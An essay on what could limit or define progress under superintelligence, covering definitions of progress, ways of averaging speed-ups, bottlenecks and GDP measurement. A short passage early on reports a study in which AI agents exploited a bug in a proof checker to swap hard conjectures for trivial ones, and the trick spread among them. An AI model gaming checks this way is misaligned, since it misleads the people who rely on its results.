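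Genewein and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, examine what might slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. They agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind that reaches infinity in a finite time, is a strong assumption. They expect friction to make growth level off eventually but don't know when. More computing power might overcome several of the frictions they list. For example, if human writing runs out as training data, AI systems could generate more data by practising in simulations.

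It is less clear that computing power would solve the evaluation problem. A self-improving system needs to know which changes are improvements, but people may be unable to judge work beyond their own ability, and automatic graders can be fooled. In one study, an AI agent trying to prove difficult mathematical conjectures found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents tried to report the cheating, which suggests that AI could help police it. But a self-improvement loop that rewarded such tricks would raise scores without improving the AI.

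They also discuss an "abstraction barrier". They doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian writing could reason its way to general relativity. Present models may also depend on concepts that people have already formed. If so, superintelligence would have to develop new concepts by observing and experimenting, and the pace of physical experiments would limit it again.

People may also slow AI down on purpose. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A serious accident could bring much stricter rules. Genewein and colleagues think competition between countries may override such pressure, because a country that holds back risks falling behind. A superintelligence might be able to design a better reactor or a faster chip, but people would still decide, partly on political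 grounds, whether to let it build them.

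## How does the definition of progress change the verdict on superintelligence?

Whether a superintelligence would bring fast technological progress depends on what we count as progress. It might transform mathematics within a year and leave the power supply much as it was, because a government can refuse to license a reactor but can't stop anyone from proving a theorem.

One claim is that superintelligence would make technology progress ten times as fast as before for at least a decade. Benjamin Jones uses the same multiple to define transformative AI, but his model leaves open what is speeding up. It could be as narrow as finding a protein's shape or as broad as productivity in the whole economy.

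### One claim under five definitions

| If progress means | Inputs that matter most | The claim is right if | The claim is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Thinking and, outside mathematics, data | Scientists answer a century's worth of open questions in a decade, including ones that need experiments | Proofs multiply, but questions that need new measurements take as long as ever |
| Best performance achieved | Experiments, instruments, materials and room below the physical limits | Typical technologies double their performance every few months | Only software speeds up |
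| Technology in ordinary use | Factories, prices, permits and willing buyers | New products reach half of households in a tenth of the usual time | Prototypes improve quickly, but people adopt them at the old pace |
| Productivity | Automation of nearly every task, including the slow ones | Total factor productivity grows by about 12% a year for ten years | It grows by only a few per cent a year long after AI has surpassed people at nearly all thinking |
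| Welfare | Medicine, safety, free time and a wide sharing of the gains | Life expectancy rises by more than two years every year | Output soars, but people live no longer and no better |

The claim is most likely to be true if progress means new knowledge, since thinking is the main input. To test it fairly, experts would need to list open questions in advance and estimate when people would have answered each one without AI. Otherwise we would notice only the successes, such as the proofs of autumn 2026.

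If progress means best performance, the claim of a tenfold speedup can't be true of every technology. The average technology improves by about 19% a year. At ten times that rate, it would double in a little over four months instead of a little under four years. Lamps, however, are less than a factor of two from the physical limit on light per watt. At ten times their historical rate of 3.5% a year, they would reach it in about two years and then stop improving. Software has far more room to improve, so the verdict depends on which technologies we include.

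If progress means products coming into ordinary use, it can take decades. Refrigerators took about 24 years to reach half of American households, and dishwashers took about 85. To make this happen ten times faster, in about two and a half years and eight and a half years, superintelligence would have to make such products much cheaper or people much richer, as well as improve the designs.

Productivity is the easiest measure of progress to check because statisticians already publish it. American output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), drawing on the same release, reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Ten times the earlier rate would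 be 15% a year. These figures can't refute a claim about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, but today's AI has clearly had no such effect. Much of the improvement since 2019 also came before AI could do much research or office work.

For welfare, even the starting rate is in dispute. Trammell and Jones's main estimate is 2.3% a year, and ten times that rate would multiply lifetime utility by eight in a decade. But their estimate turns negative if the interest rate is high enough, and then "ten times as fast" would mean a steeper decline. Life expectancy is a narrower but clearer measure. The highest life expectancy of any country rose by about three months a year between 1840 and 2000. At ten times that pace, it would rise by two and a half years every year, and mortality statistics would soon show the change.

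Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* describes another measure of welfare, which combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. France's GDP per person in 2007 was 67% of the United States', but France did better on some of the other indicators. If people used superintelligence to produce the same amount in half the hours, GDP would not grow, but this measure would rise.

### How the choice of average can decide the matter

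Each definition covers many fields, and AI would not speed them all up equally. To see how much the method of averaging matters, we can use an invented example in which AI speeds up four equally important fields by factors of 100, 10, 2 and 1.1.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-ups of 100, 10, 2 and 1.1 | 28 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| The fastest field speeds up 1,000 times instead of 100 | 253 | 12 | 2.6 |
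| The slowest field speeds up 2.2 times instead of 1.1 | 29 | 8.1 | 3.8 |

Of the three means, only the arithmetic mean makes the claim of a tenfold speed-up true in the first row, even though everyone agrees about what happened in each field.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate when results from the four fields add up and nobody needs all four. If each field used to make ten discoveries a year, the total rises 28-fold, from 40 a year to 1,131. But 88% of the new discoveries come from a single field.

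The harmonic mean is appropriate when a goal requires work in every field, one after another. If a new treatment used to take ten years of work in each of four fields, it now takes 0.1, 1, 5 and 9.1 years, or about 15 years in total instead of 40. Speeding up the fastest field further would save at most another five weeks.

The geometric mean lies between the two and suits an index in which doubling the pace of any field counts equally. With this mean, a doubling in one field fully offsets a halving in another. That may be reasonable for a general score of technical progress, but not for a treatment that needs advances in both fields.

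A sector's weight in productivity is its share of spending, which usually shrinks as its products become almost free, so productivity doesn't follow any one of these means.

Suppose the four fields are sectors of an economy that each used to improve by 1% a year, and now improve by 100%, 10%, 2% and 1.1%. Each starts with a quarter of spending, workers can move freely between them, and the complementarity parameter θ is −1. Productivity then grows by about 20% in the first year but by less than 5% in the tenth. Over the decade it rises 2.55-fold, just short of the 2.7-fold rise that a century at the old rate would bring. If workers can't change sectors, it rises only 1.9-fold, which would take about 65 years at the old rate. So whether this economy satisfies the claim can depend on whether progress is measured over the first year or the whole decade.

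### The double bottleneck

Jones calls the combined effect of slow research tasks and slow fields a "double bottleneck". The tasks that AI can't speed up limit progress within each field, and the slow fields limit the economy because people need what those fields produce.

The invented figures can illustrate both stages. Suppose thinking originally makes up 99% of the work in the first field, 90% in the second, 50% in the third and 9% in the fourth, and superintelligence makes it instantaneous. The remaining work is 1%, 10%, 50% and 91% of the original, so the fields progress 100, 10, 2 and 1.1 times as fast. A goal that needs equal amounts of work from all four fields still has 38% of its work left, so people reach it only 2.6 times as fast, even though thinking was 62% of the work.

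Jones thinks health has the same structure. People depend on many organs and can die if any one fails. If researchers cured every cancer but made no progress on heart disease, stroke or dementia, most of the people they saved would eventually die of those instead. Speeding up cancer research tenfold would therefore speed up gains in life expectancy by much less.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add up progress across fields, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Jones describes products and economies that need several fields at once. Farming shows how much the two approaches can differ. It was one of the largest employers in the United States in 1900, and after enormous gains in productivity it now produces less than 1% of GDP. Anyone who counts better tractors and crops as progress should give those gains full weight, but a further tenfold improvement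 in farming would do little for the productivity of the whole economy today.

The second bottleneck also depends on the slow fields staying slow and on people needing them. If progress in the fast fields led to robots that could run the slow fields' experiments, the fourth field would have less than 91% of its work left.

### What a century of progress counts

To say that progress is ten times as fast, we also need to know how fast it would have been otherwise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a very broad list of advances between 1925 and 2025, including quantum theory, penicillin, the internet and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but also feminism, fascism and population ethics. In a footnote, it defines "technological progress" to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as technology.

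MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, however, counts only the 3.5-fold rise in total factor productivity that a century of growth at 1.25% a year would bring. Progress could match the list without raising productivity that much. For example, superintelligent philosophers and mathematicians might produce a hundred years' worth of new theories in a decade and hardly affect productivity. Productivity could also rise 3.5-fold with few new ideas, if robots made existing products cheaply enough.

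The baseline may fall. If growth without AI would have slowed from 1.25% to 0.6% a year as populations stopped growing, tenfold progress would mean growth of 6% a year instead of 12.5%. That would be ten times the growth rate without AI, but only about five times the past rate.

Official figures probably understate the growth that comes from new and better goods, as they did with electric light. Feldstein (2017) argues this in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, and Groshen, Moyer and colleagues, who worked on the American statistics, agree. The error wouldn't affect comparisons of growth rates if statisticians always missed the same proportion of growth. But they would probably miss a larger proportion during unusually rapid invention, so a true tenfold acceleration would look smaller in the official figures.

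Measures of progress already diverge widely for AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American spending on computing for AI grew by about 144% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the price of using a model of a given quality fell by about 94% a year. Adjusted for quality, AI output therefore grew by more than 2,000% a year, while GDP grew moderately.

Korinek and McKelvey compare this to computer chips, whose performance grew enormously while their share of the economy stayed small, because each generation was so much cheaper. They calculate that if all the gains in AI quality had passed straight into finished goods and services, GDP growth would have been at most 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The real effect was probably far smaller, since their adjustment relies on test scores, and a model that does twice as well on a test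 may not be twice as useful. But they think the gap could matter more if AI replaces labour, because the gains from chips always depended on people using them.

### Why GDP might not explode even if technology does

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, extends the string-quartet example to argue more broadly that even perfectly measured GDP is a poor way to compare possible futures. GDP usually shows which of two countries or decades is more prosperous. But if all we knew about each possible future was how fast GDP had grown by 2046, Trammell thinks we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

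One reason is that researchers may divide their attention. In a simple version of Trammell's argument, if they all work on food, its productivity grows by 5% a year. If they split their time equally among five goods, the productivity of each grows by only 1% a year, and so does GDP. People with five kinds of goods may live much better than people with only a huge supply of food, but their measured growth is a fifth as fast. This assumes that research on one good doesn't help with the others. Research on general-purpose AI probably would help with many, so the effect may be weaker for superintelligence.

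The other reason is that people stop paying for what has become abundant. Anyone can now open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so people spend their money on new books. In Trammell's model, every good goes through this in turn. Productivity in each good rises without limit until the good is free, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods. GDP therefore grows at a constant rate forever, even though one good after another becomes unlimited.

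Trammell doesn't conclude that growth in GDP will stay slow. A world where robots make everything, including more robots, could grow astonishingly fast. He estimates a 1-in-3 chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently limits GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, he sees a 1-in-4 chance that growth peaks below ten times today's rate anyway. Together these give

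1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

so somebody who expects AI to transform the world thinks our claim has only about an even chance of ever being true of GDP growth. These are rough personal estimates, and even their author calls the uncertainty huge.

GDP can also rise faster because people have lost something. Trammell notes that if beach rentals were holding growth back, a government could make GDP explode by banning them. The ban would remove a slow-growing good from the average, but people would be worse off.

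### Neutral definitions and definitions that include values

A new weapon counts as progress under most of these definitions because it adds to knowledge, improves a performance figure and may raise GDP when an army buys it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists assault rifles, biological weapons and the atomic bomb among a century of advances, alongside oral contraceptives and GPS.

Quintanilla holds that technology progresses as human power over the world grows. Because of the word "human", some technical improvements don't count as progress. If a superintelligence built better machines for its own goals and people could no longer influence what happened, performance would have risen but human power would have fallen. It is also unclear whose power counts, since a weapon, for example, gives its owner more control over the world and its victims less.

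Quintanilla's efficiency formula has a similar gap. It gives the atomic bomb a lower score for results that nobody intended, but a poison that killed exactly the people its maker wanted dead, and did nothing else, would have a perfect efficiency of 1. Quintanilla accepts that a theory of technological progress can't avoid questions of value, because somebody has to choose a technology's objectives, but he warns against treating it as a theory of moral progress.

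If progress means better lives, the verdict on superintelligence depends much more on who controls it and how they use it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a possible economy with extraordinary productivity in which a few people own nearly everything, workers have little bargaining power, and the public finds it harder to know what is true. The same technology could instead bring shorter working hours, better health and more time for friends. The Tribune reports that labour's share of American output was already down to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, though that doesn't show that AI is the cause.

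Accidents would count too. A laboratory leak that killed millions of people would immediately reduce welfare but leave scientific knowledge almost unchanged. Under the welfare definition, a superintelligence that sped up medicine and dangerous technology equally could bring negative progress.

A neutral definition of progress lets people who disagree about values still agree on whether progress has happened. It also suits questions about cause and effect, because whether more intelligence leads to more inventions has little to do with whether those inventions are good. Inventors often can't tell in advance whether their work will do good or harm. The process that makes ammonia for fertiliser, for example, also supplies explosives. A definition that leaves out harmful technology could also hide a danger. A forecaster who did not count weapons might report slow progress in a decade when weapons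 became easy to make.

The case for including values in the definition of progress is that people want technology for what it does for them. It would be odd to count a tenfold increase in things nobody wants as progress. Measures that look neutral may also contain value judgments. For example, someone who measures a pesticide by the insects it kills per dollar is assuming that harm to bees doesn't matter.

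Welfare measures also have hidden assumptions. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes a caveat from Trammell and Jones that people may pay more to avoid death because they no longer believe in heaven, rather than because their lives have become more enjoyable. Their method would record either change as a rise in welfare.

A neutral definition of progress seems better for asking what superintelligence could cause, and a definition that includes values seems better for asking whether we should want it. People make a mistake when they use the neutral definition to show that progress will be ten times as fast, and then promise that life will improve ten times as fast.

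### Which disagreements remain once the terms are fixed

Some disputes disappear once both sides say what they are measuring. If one person cites the Jacobian conjecture as evidence of an explosion in progress and another cites ordinary productivity figures as evidence against it, both are right about what they are measuring. The same applies to a forecaster who expects a century of discoveries in a decade and an economist who expects 4% growth over the same period.

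Trammell suggests choosing a measure to fit the question. Energy use shows how fast civilisation is using up the universe's resources, and the value of a statistical life helps show how well off people are. GDP growth might even be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to roughly the things they spend money on.

Other disagreements don't depend on how progress is defined. Benjamin Jones could agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse to measure only the time it takes to develop a cancer drug, and they might still disagree about how many experiments a superintelligence could skip and how soon machines will be able to run the rest.

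*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, examines how much of the dispute between its two groups of authors is about words. One group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and the other expects gradual change like that from electricity or the internet. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups then agreed that AI would be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that it would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next ten years.

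Their remaining disagreement is about what it takes to build such a system. The first group expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The second thinks nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, but it was already making major discoveries in mathematics by October 2026.
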